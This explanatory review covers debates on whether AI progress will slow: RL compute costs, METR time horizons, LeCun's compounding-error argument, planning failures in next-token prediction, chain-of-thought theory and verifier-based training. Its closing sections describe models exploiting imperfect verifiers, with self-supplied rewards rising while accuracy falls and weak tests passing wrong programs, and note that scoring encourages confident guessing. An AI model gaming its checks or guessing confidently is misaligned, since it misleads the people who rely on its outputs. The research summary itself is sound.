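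The argument about training begins with how little reinforcement learning companies did at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computing power for it as for pretraining. The table shows how each further tenfold increase affects the total bill:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute rises by a factor of |
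|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached 100% in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord thought that the other leading companies were not far behind, and that growth would no longer be cheap after one more tenfold increase.

Ord also estimated that the returns on reinforcement learning are poor. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This estimate is the weakest step in the argument, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis and the chart describes one early method. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*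 (2026) points out that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as plain GRPO.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses METR's data on how the time horizon grows with spending per task. It divides the cost of an attempt by the time the task would take a person, and compares the resulting hourly rate with the roughly $120 an hour a human engineer costs. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical task lengths, but much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time. If each new record requires a higher hourly rate, the METR trend will increasingly describe work that is too expensive to give to models.

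Ord calls this moderate evidence. It covers only a few models, and METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models, which looked the most expensive, may have been several times too high.

### Greenblatt's reply

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt replies that rising costs are not a problem if the tasks are getting bigger. A person also costs ten times as much for ten hours of work as for one. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $6, and its successor does a ten-hour task for $60. If a person costs $120 an hour, both models cost 5% as much as a person, and the same kind of progress can happen again. If the successor instead costs $600, it costs half as much as a person, which leaves little room for another gain of that kind. Greenblatt counts only this second case as inference scaling, and suspects that most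 progress in 2025 was of the first kind. The reply's charts are illustrations that use invented data.

The distinction seems right, and it fits AISI's finding that token use rises no faster than the time a person would need. But it doesn't account for Ord's hourly rates, which already adjust for task length. The two disagree about whether cost relative to a person has risen, and data on more models could settle that.

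The best evidence against Ord comes from tests that give every model the same token limit. AISI found that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the 80% time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so larger token limits can't explain that growth. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks where they compared models at equal token limits. Some of the newer models cost more per token, so equal tokens need not mean equal cost.

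Using more tokens explains part of the headline trend. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year according to a very rough estimate by Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to get the same score, at about a third of the cost. If costs fell tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that small, cheap models may look better on benchmarks than they are in real use. Even so, if costs fall this fast, Ord's growing gap between what models can do and what is worth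 paying for would become a delay of perhaps a year or two.

### The forecast of a slowdown

If the faster trend came from a one-off rise in reinforcement learning, time horizons should have begun to grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. Before reasoning models, time horizons doubled about every seven months. If growth had returned to that rate after Opus 4.5, leading models would have reached about 8 hours by April 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, though with a wide margin of error. By May, the best models were probably near the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

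METR's later assessments also indicate that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. So the slowdown did not happen in 2026, at least for work that a program can check. Pretraining also improved quickly that year, so Ord's suggestion in October 2025 that companies may no longer be able to turn more computing power into more intelligence looks wrong.

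The reasoning behind the forecast may have been sounder than the forecast itself. If pretraining became the main source of progress in 2026 just as the gains from reinforcement learning slowed, the overall trend would not show the slowdown. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power between the two, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

It is too early to tell whether the forecast for 2027 is right. If the easy growth in reinforcement learning is over, continued rapid progress would have to come from better training methods, better training problems or better base models.

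## Whether next-token prediction limits what models can produce

Better training changes which tokens a model is likely to write, but the model still writes them one at a time. Critics give four main reasons to expect this to limit what a model can produce. Small errors may add up over a long answer, training may fail to teach planning, a single pass through the model may be too little computation for a hard question, and reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do.

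### Errors that add up

The best-known argument comes from LeCun. In the posts that *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page, reproduces, he supposes that every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If one token in a thousand goes wrong,

0.999^1,000 = 0.368

0.999^10,000 = 0.000045

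If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of making an answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Training can lower that error rate, but Yann LeCun holds that it can't remove the problem, and that the solution is to stop generating text one token at a time. He told a New York University seminar in September 2025 that models that work this way "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar*.

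The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists three in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann LeCun*.

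The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose that a model still goes wrong at one token in a thousand, but that once it is off course, each further token has a 1% chance of bringing it back. Over a long text, the chance of being on course settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.91

and stays there however long the text becomes. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum reply, points out that models which write out their reasoning do recover. They can put down a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

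Agents now write a million tokens or more on a single job. If every error were fatal, an agent that succeeded at half of such jobs could average at most about one error per 1.4 million tokens. Models make visible false starts far more often than that, so most of their errors can't be fatal.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that errors in most tokens hardly matter, citing studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. On its own, this means that the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly. If 9% of tokens are critical and one in a thousand of those goes wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens is right 41% of the time, but one of 100,000 tokens only 0.01% of the time. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and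 colleagues suggest that it does, but they have not measured it.

Models do not automatically recover from their own errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but leave the same error uncorrected in their own output. The paper reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently could correct the error but needed something to trigger the correction.

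### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a counterpart to LeCun's formula for whole tasks. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a person would need. The agent's chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and METR's 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

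The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. The 80% horizon should be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But for Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates were 27 and 289 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, which lets the failure rate change during a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

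P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
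| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times the 50% horizon | 0.0015% | 2.6% | 14% |

Agents therefore do much better on very long tasks, but worse on short ones, than they would if errors compounded. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value because the gap between its two horizons is wide. Its estimated k was similar to that of other models, which Ord finds puzzling and attributes to a lack of data.

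A falling failure rate could mean that agents correct their mistakes, and that people correct more of theirs, but it can also come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. The agent soon fails the hard tasks, so the ones it works on for longer without failing are mostly easy. Ord raises a similar possibility about the human data, which combine people of different ability.

METR's repeated runs are stronger evidence against the compounding argument. Random slips would make a model pass some runs of a task and fail others, but it usually passes all of them or fails all of them. Most failures therefore seem to come from something the model can't do or consistently does wrong.

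None of this makes the models reliable. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time on 12-hour tasks, the constant-rate model implies that it succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. With k at 0.6, that limit falls to 37 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord says it typically gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the formula with k does. Much useful work requires 99% reliability, but nobody can yet tell which estimate is right.

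### Carrying out a long plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured compounding errors directly with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

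All but the smallest models were almost always correct on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues filled the record of earlier turns with chosen proportions of right and wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Next-token prediction may explain this, since a wrong answer is a likely continuation of a text full of wrong answers. Larger models handled long records better but were just as vulnerable to the errors in them.

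LeCun's assumption of independent errors was too optimistic for these models, because one error made the next more likely. But the accuracy of reasoning models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have directed the models more toward correct results and less toward plausible continuations. Another possibility is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the text, so the models worked out each turn afresh.

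They also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and any one of them made the answer wrong, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. This shows that the error rate, which LeCun's argument treats as fixed, can fall a long way within one generation of models. It doesn't show that GPT-5 could follow a plan of 2,176 different steps, because the task is artificial and a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel.

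### Why models state falsehoods

In the podcast, LeCun also blames compounding errors for hallucinations, the falsehoods that models state with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a cause that would apply even to a one-word answer. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they argue, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

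Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. On this account, next-token prediction explains why base models make factual errors, but finished models state those errors confidently in large part because of how developers score the models. Developers can change the scoring without replacing next-token prediction.

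### A plan that training fails to teach

Compounding errors are failures to carry out a plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a case in which training never teaches the model to plan. They point out that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution of text. LeCun's argument also assumes that training has produced a fairly accurate predictor that makes occasional errors, but Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple task on which training doesn't produce one.

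The task is to find a path through a star-shaped network. Several arms lead out from a starting point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Suppose that the start is 5, the goal is 31, and the model sees these links in random order:

22→9, 5→12, 40→31, 8→22, 12→40, 5→8

The right answer is 5, 12, 40, 31. It is easy to find by starting at the goal and working backwards, since only one link leads into each number.

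During ordinary training, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it must predict. Once it has seen "5, 12", it can find the next number without planning by looking for the link that begins with 12. The same shortcut gives 31. Only the choice between 12 and 8 requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

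The model quickly learns the shortcut, and after that it can learn to look ahead only from that one choice. This is very difficult because a model that has learned to trace back some of the links, but not all of them, still picks the wrong arm about as often as before. Training therefore does not reinforce partial progress. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to find the right procedure grows exponentially with the number of steps.

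They trained transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, on 200,000 such networks. The models learned the training examples perfectly. On new networks of the same shape, they did no better than picking an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even though the goal was usually on another arm.

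Small changes to the training solved the problem:

- When the models had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even small ones learned the task.
- Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct answer in the input with meaningless placeholders, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the network alone. Most of the models couldn't learn even the training examples this way, but on some of the easier networks it worked. Those models learned the end of the path first.
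- *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model can reliably solve the task if it learns to predict tokens from any part of the surrounding text, including what comes later.

The failure comes from the training method, since the same models could learn the solution. Its implications for today's systems are less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on novels learn to invent a conflict without planning its resolution, but they say this is hard to test.

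Reasoning models can avoid this problem by tracing the path backwards in their working before writing the answer, which turns the hard version of the task into the easy one. Reinforcement learning also scores the model's own attempts, so the input contains no correct answer to copy from. But it can reward a backwards trace only if the model sometimes writes one. Otherwise, it can reward only lucky guesses.

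### What a model cannot compute in one pass

LeCun also objects that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, whereas a person thinks longer about a harder problem.

This does restrict what a model can compute for a single token. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 36 or 92 in LeCun's examples. That number roughly limits how long a calculation can be when each step needs the result of the one before. For example, a model might be told each swap in a shuffle of five cups and asked for the final order. The layers may be enough for a few swaps, but as far as theorists can tell, a model that has to answer at once will run out of layers if there are thousands.

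A model can avoid this by writing down the order of the cups after every swap. Each line is easy to work out because it depends only on the previous line and one new swap. As *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains, writing T intermediate steps raises the number of calculations a model can do in sequence from a fixed number to T.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from writing different numbers of intermediate tokens before it answers. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens. The last row comes from a later survey of such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

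| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class of calculations that need few steps in sequence |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Following any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is some power of n |
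| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

Writing out intermediate steps provably extends what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that this benefit continues however many steps are allowed. Once transformers may write at least n steps on an input of length n, even a slight increase, such as from n to n^1.01, lets them solve problems that they could not solve before.

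These theorems counter the claim that next-token prediction rules out certain calculations by proving that suitable weights exist. They don't show that models will learn those weights, and the path-finding task shows that training can fail to find them. The limits in the upper rows also depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal note that writing so many steps with a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. LeCun's objection therefore still applies to efficiency. In the podcast he accepts that models can search for answers by generating many and keeping the best, but calls this horribly inefficient compared with improving a single answer before turning it into words.

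### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), researchers at Apple tested whether written reasoning helps models as much in practice as theory allows. They gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.

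The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. The researchers ruled out a shortage of space because the models had room for far longer answers and usually went wrong early. With eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move came at around move 40, and with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, within roughly the first 100. The researchers interpreted these failures as a limit on reasoning.

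Sinha and colleagues think the models failed in execution, since they started with the right plan and followed it for many moves. Arithmetic supports this view. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse as the puzzle grows. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks almost never. Its first mistake would also tend to come in the first hundred or so moves, whatever the size of the puzzle.

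*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of asking them to list all 32,767 moves. Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The comment argues that a long solution doesn't make a problem hard, because each move in the puzzle follows from a simple rule. The test is less impressive as evidence of reasoning, since the program is a standard exercise that models will have seen many times in training.

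*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the Apple researchers also included unsolvable versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river. But it also describes a finding that a constant error rate doesn't explain. Past a certain puzzle size, the models wrote less, even though they had room to write more. So the models of early 2025 did not always use the written steps that, in theory, they need. GPT-5's 2,176 correct additions a few months later suggest that training could change this behavior.

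### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If writing out their reasoning lets models do more, their limits depend heavily on whether reinforcement learning can teach them new kinds of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training has so far mostly made models better at finding answers they could already produce.

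"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each.

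For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 80% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve only half as many of the problems. Yue and colleagues saw a milder form of this as their model trained. It solved 42.5% of the training problems at the first attempt, up from 26.1%, but the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

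A model might reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems. Of 25 hard questions that the base model had answered correctly in one set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

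This result is unsurprising, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that sometimes appear. But learning to solve one problem can help a model solve another that it previously couldn't. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems. They report that it beat its starting model at pass@k on many tests, and solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, an order chosen to help the model learn.

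Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods of the time. They mostly studied small models and short training runs, though some of the later tests began with distilled models. The model answered once, without tools or feedback. They expect that larger runs, better exploration and tasks with many turns might change the result, and companies have since moved in that direction.

Calling the base model an upper bound is also a problem because it gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would eventually write anything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only practical numbers of attempts. For long solutions, whether the base model is an upper bound depends on that limit. If a proof has ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it would find the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises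 each step to 90%, the model finds the proof in about one attempt in three. Training would then make the proof practical to find, even though the base model could already produce every step.

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, it can therefore greatly increase what the model can do in practice, and the gain grows with the length of the task. Models have since proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so reinforcement learning has not confined them to what people had already written.

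### Tools around the model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that they have improved. But in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from symbolic tools, meaning conventional software such as code interpreters, programs that check answers, and the harness that runs the model in a loop. If so, the gains don't show that scaling up language models will keep working. He counts the gains as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

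Tools clearly affect how much a model can produce correctly. A model that makes one mistake per hundred moves can't list the solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it can write a program that a computer runs without mistakes. A test suite can also catch an error that the model would have missed in its own output. In terms of LeCun's formula, writing a program reduces the number of tokens that have to be right, and a test suite makes errors recoverable.

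Tools probably don't explain most of the progress. METR gives older models tools too, and they still do far worse than newer ones on the same tasks, so models must have become better at using them. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is measured without tools, fell faster in 2026 than before. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested also did their additions without a calculator. Marcus may still be right in a weaker sense, because code interpreters and proof checkers also supply rewards during training. Conventional software may therefore have helped models improve even on tests where they can't use it.

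Whether an ability comes from the model or its tools matters little to somebody who wants to know what AI will be able to do. People with pencil and paper can multiply numbers that they couldn't multiply mentally, and few people would call mental arithmetic the limit of human mathematics. Similarly, the restrictions on a single pass, or on a long answer written without any checks, limit the bare model. A system that can write notes, run programs and try again isn't bound by them in the same way, though it uses more computation.

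Marcus expects the tools to work best in programming and mathematics, where software can verify an answer, and to help less with informal problems. A harness can have the model write a thousand business strategies, but no interpreter can test which one is good. The system then has to rely on the model's own judgement, including its judgement of text it has just written. The blind spot in self-correction does the most harm in these cases.

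## Automatic checking as a condition for training gains

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior a verifier rewards. Because a training run needs far more attempts scored than people could read, the method works best on tasks that software can check. How much training can improve a model therefore depends partly on which tasks those are, and on what happens when the check is wrong.

### Easy to check, hard to produce

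A sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve because the solver has to try many combinations of numbers, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as calculating it, since the obvious way to check is to do the addition again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it made people healthier would take years.

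The examples come from the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, marking a mathematics problem takes no effort, and a good set of tests can judge any number of programs. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". A task is more verifiable the better it meets five conditions:

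- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- The verifier can handle many solutions at once.
- Its verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- It can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem that meets all five criteria within a few years. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, which Google's AlphaEvolve tackled by guessing and checking on a large scale. Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who asks how far an AI can "practice" a task by starting afresh, trying many times and getting a reward.

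The main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But as Wei says, a benchmark that didn't meet them would struggle to become popular, so the benchmark record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Easy checking is also not enough. A website can check a password instantly, but practice will not teach a model to guess a random one, because a near miss gets no more reward than any other wrong guess. The law excludes such cases because it covers only solvable tasks, but people cannot always tell in advance which tasks are solvable. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that even a perfect verifier cannot help with problems that a model never gets right.

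### The generation-verification gap

If checking is easier than producing, a model might be able to improve by marking its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much it could gain. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is the average score. Reweighting can mean throwing away the answers that g rates poorly. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts, and 52% of the answers it approves are right. The gap is 12 percentage points. The largest possible gap is 60 points, so the relative gap is 20%.

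Song and colleagues had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems and then judge every answer. The smallest models gained nothing from their own judgements. With the more reliable ways of judging, such as explaining an answer's merits before scoring it out of 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The absolute gap did not, because better models have less room to improve. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was wider with a stronger judge and narrower with a stronger writer, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

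The gap was close to zero on trivia. It was also close to zero on small sudoku puzzles, except for the largest models. The table shows the results for three Qwen-2 models, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Weights | Trivia, right before filtering | Trivia gap | Sudoku, right before filtering | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
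| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Trivia behaves this way because recognising the right answer seems to take the same knowledge as giving it. The sudoku result is more surprising, since a completed puzzle is easy to check. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training text contained many examples of mathematics being marked but very little sudoku. So the fact that a task is easy to check in theory helps only if the particular verifier can check it.

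They then trained each model on the answers it had generated and approved, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The models got more questions right at the first attempt but solved fewer questions than before when given many attempts.

This can happen because a model's misjudgements aren't random. If a judge approved every right answer and a random 20% of the wrong ones, each round would multiply the odds of a right answer by five. A model that started at 50% would reach 83% after one round, 96% after two and 99% after three. In practice, the wrong answers that remain after a round or two are mostly ones that the model finds convincing, so asking for its opinion again adds no information. Song and colleagues likewise think that the models settled on wrong answers to some questions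 and lost rare right ones that they had failed to recognise.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) qualifies the trivia result. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and taught them to eight open models. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. Further training on unrelated facts made recall collapse, while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true.

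GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real data from 2002 to 2024. For events with little written about them, they could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it, and with a lot they could also recall it. They reached this last stage soonest for share prices, later for basketball scores and never fully for winning lottery numbers.

Both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues mostly showed models an answer from an outside source, whereas Song and colleagues had each model choose among its own answers. A model that cannot recall a fact will rarely write the right answer, so it can rarely use its ability to recognise that answer unless a search engine or another model proposes it.

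### Training on unchecked output

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and without selection this can make models worse with each generation. If a model uses an unusual idea in one text out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 of its texts will not contain the idea. A new model trained only on those texts would be unlikely to use the idea, and its successors would have even less chance of learning it. Mistakes also pass from one generation to the next. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety "model collapse".

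Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reliable verifier prevented such a collapse. The verifier keeps mistakes from building up, so each generation of the model can learn from text that is better than the previous one's average output. It cannot restore ideas missing from the text, so fresh human writing or text from a different model would still help.

Something similar happens in reinforcement learning when a model supplies its own reward. In one common method, the model answers a question many times and the training program rewards the most frequent answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a run in which the accuracy of this reward fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Such methods can work well on small sets of problems, but in one study every reward of this kind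 eventually led to collapse on a full training set.

In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, obtaining correct answers from an outside source for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. Self-training therefore seems to need an outside check, but only on some of the problems.

### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

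Most checks let some wrong answers through. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are right, and that the verifier passes all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.69

If only 1% of the answers are right, the share falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.17

These shares stay at 69% and 17% however many answers the model samples, because more sampling adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. The pass@k formula gives much higher figures because it ignores the problem of picking the right answer.

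Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this argument on short programming problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which programs were correct. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the larger set. In many cases a weaker model's accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no amount of computing power would have let the weaker model catch up.

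They also asked how many attempts would be worthwhile if wrong answers did harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the compute used. A model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts. The remaining problems are mostly hard, so a program that passes the check later is more likely to be wrong. Proof checkers are an exception, since they don't pass invalid proofs.

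This limit applies to one model with one verifier. With the same verifier, increasing the model's share of right answers from 1% to 10% would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 69%. For the original model, adding a second check that also passed 5% of wrong answers, independently of the first, would raise that share from 17% to 80%. Independence is hard to get, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

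A verifier that scores answers can do better than one that only passes or fails them. If raising the pass mark removes wrong answers faster than right ones, a developer can set it very high and sample until an answer passes. Gupta and Joshi summarise later theory in which the accuracy that sampling can reach depends on how the verifier performs at its strictest settings. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that model judges chose better among attempts at long agent tasks when they used a finer scale, judged each attempt several times and assessed each criterion separately.

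### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

The 69% limit doesn't carry over directly to training. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so the share of right answers can rise from one step to the next, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises with it. Rad and colleagues show that, when a verifier's errors are random, the direction of learning depends on one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

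In the example above, J is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. Training improves the model if J is positive, has no effect if J is zero and makes the model worse if J is negative. According to the theory, a model trained with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as one trained with a perfect verifier, but more slowly. Experiments with a small programming model reproduced the switch from improvement to decline at J = 0.

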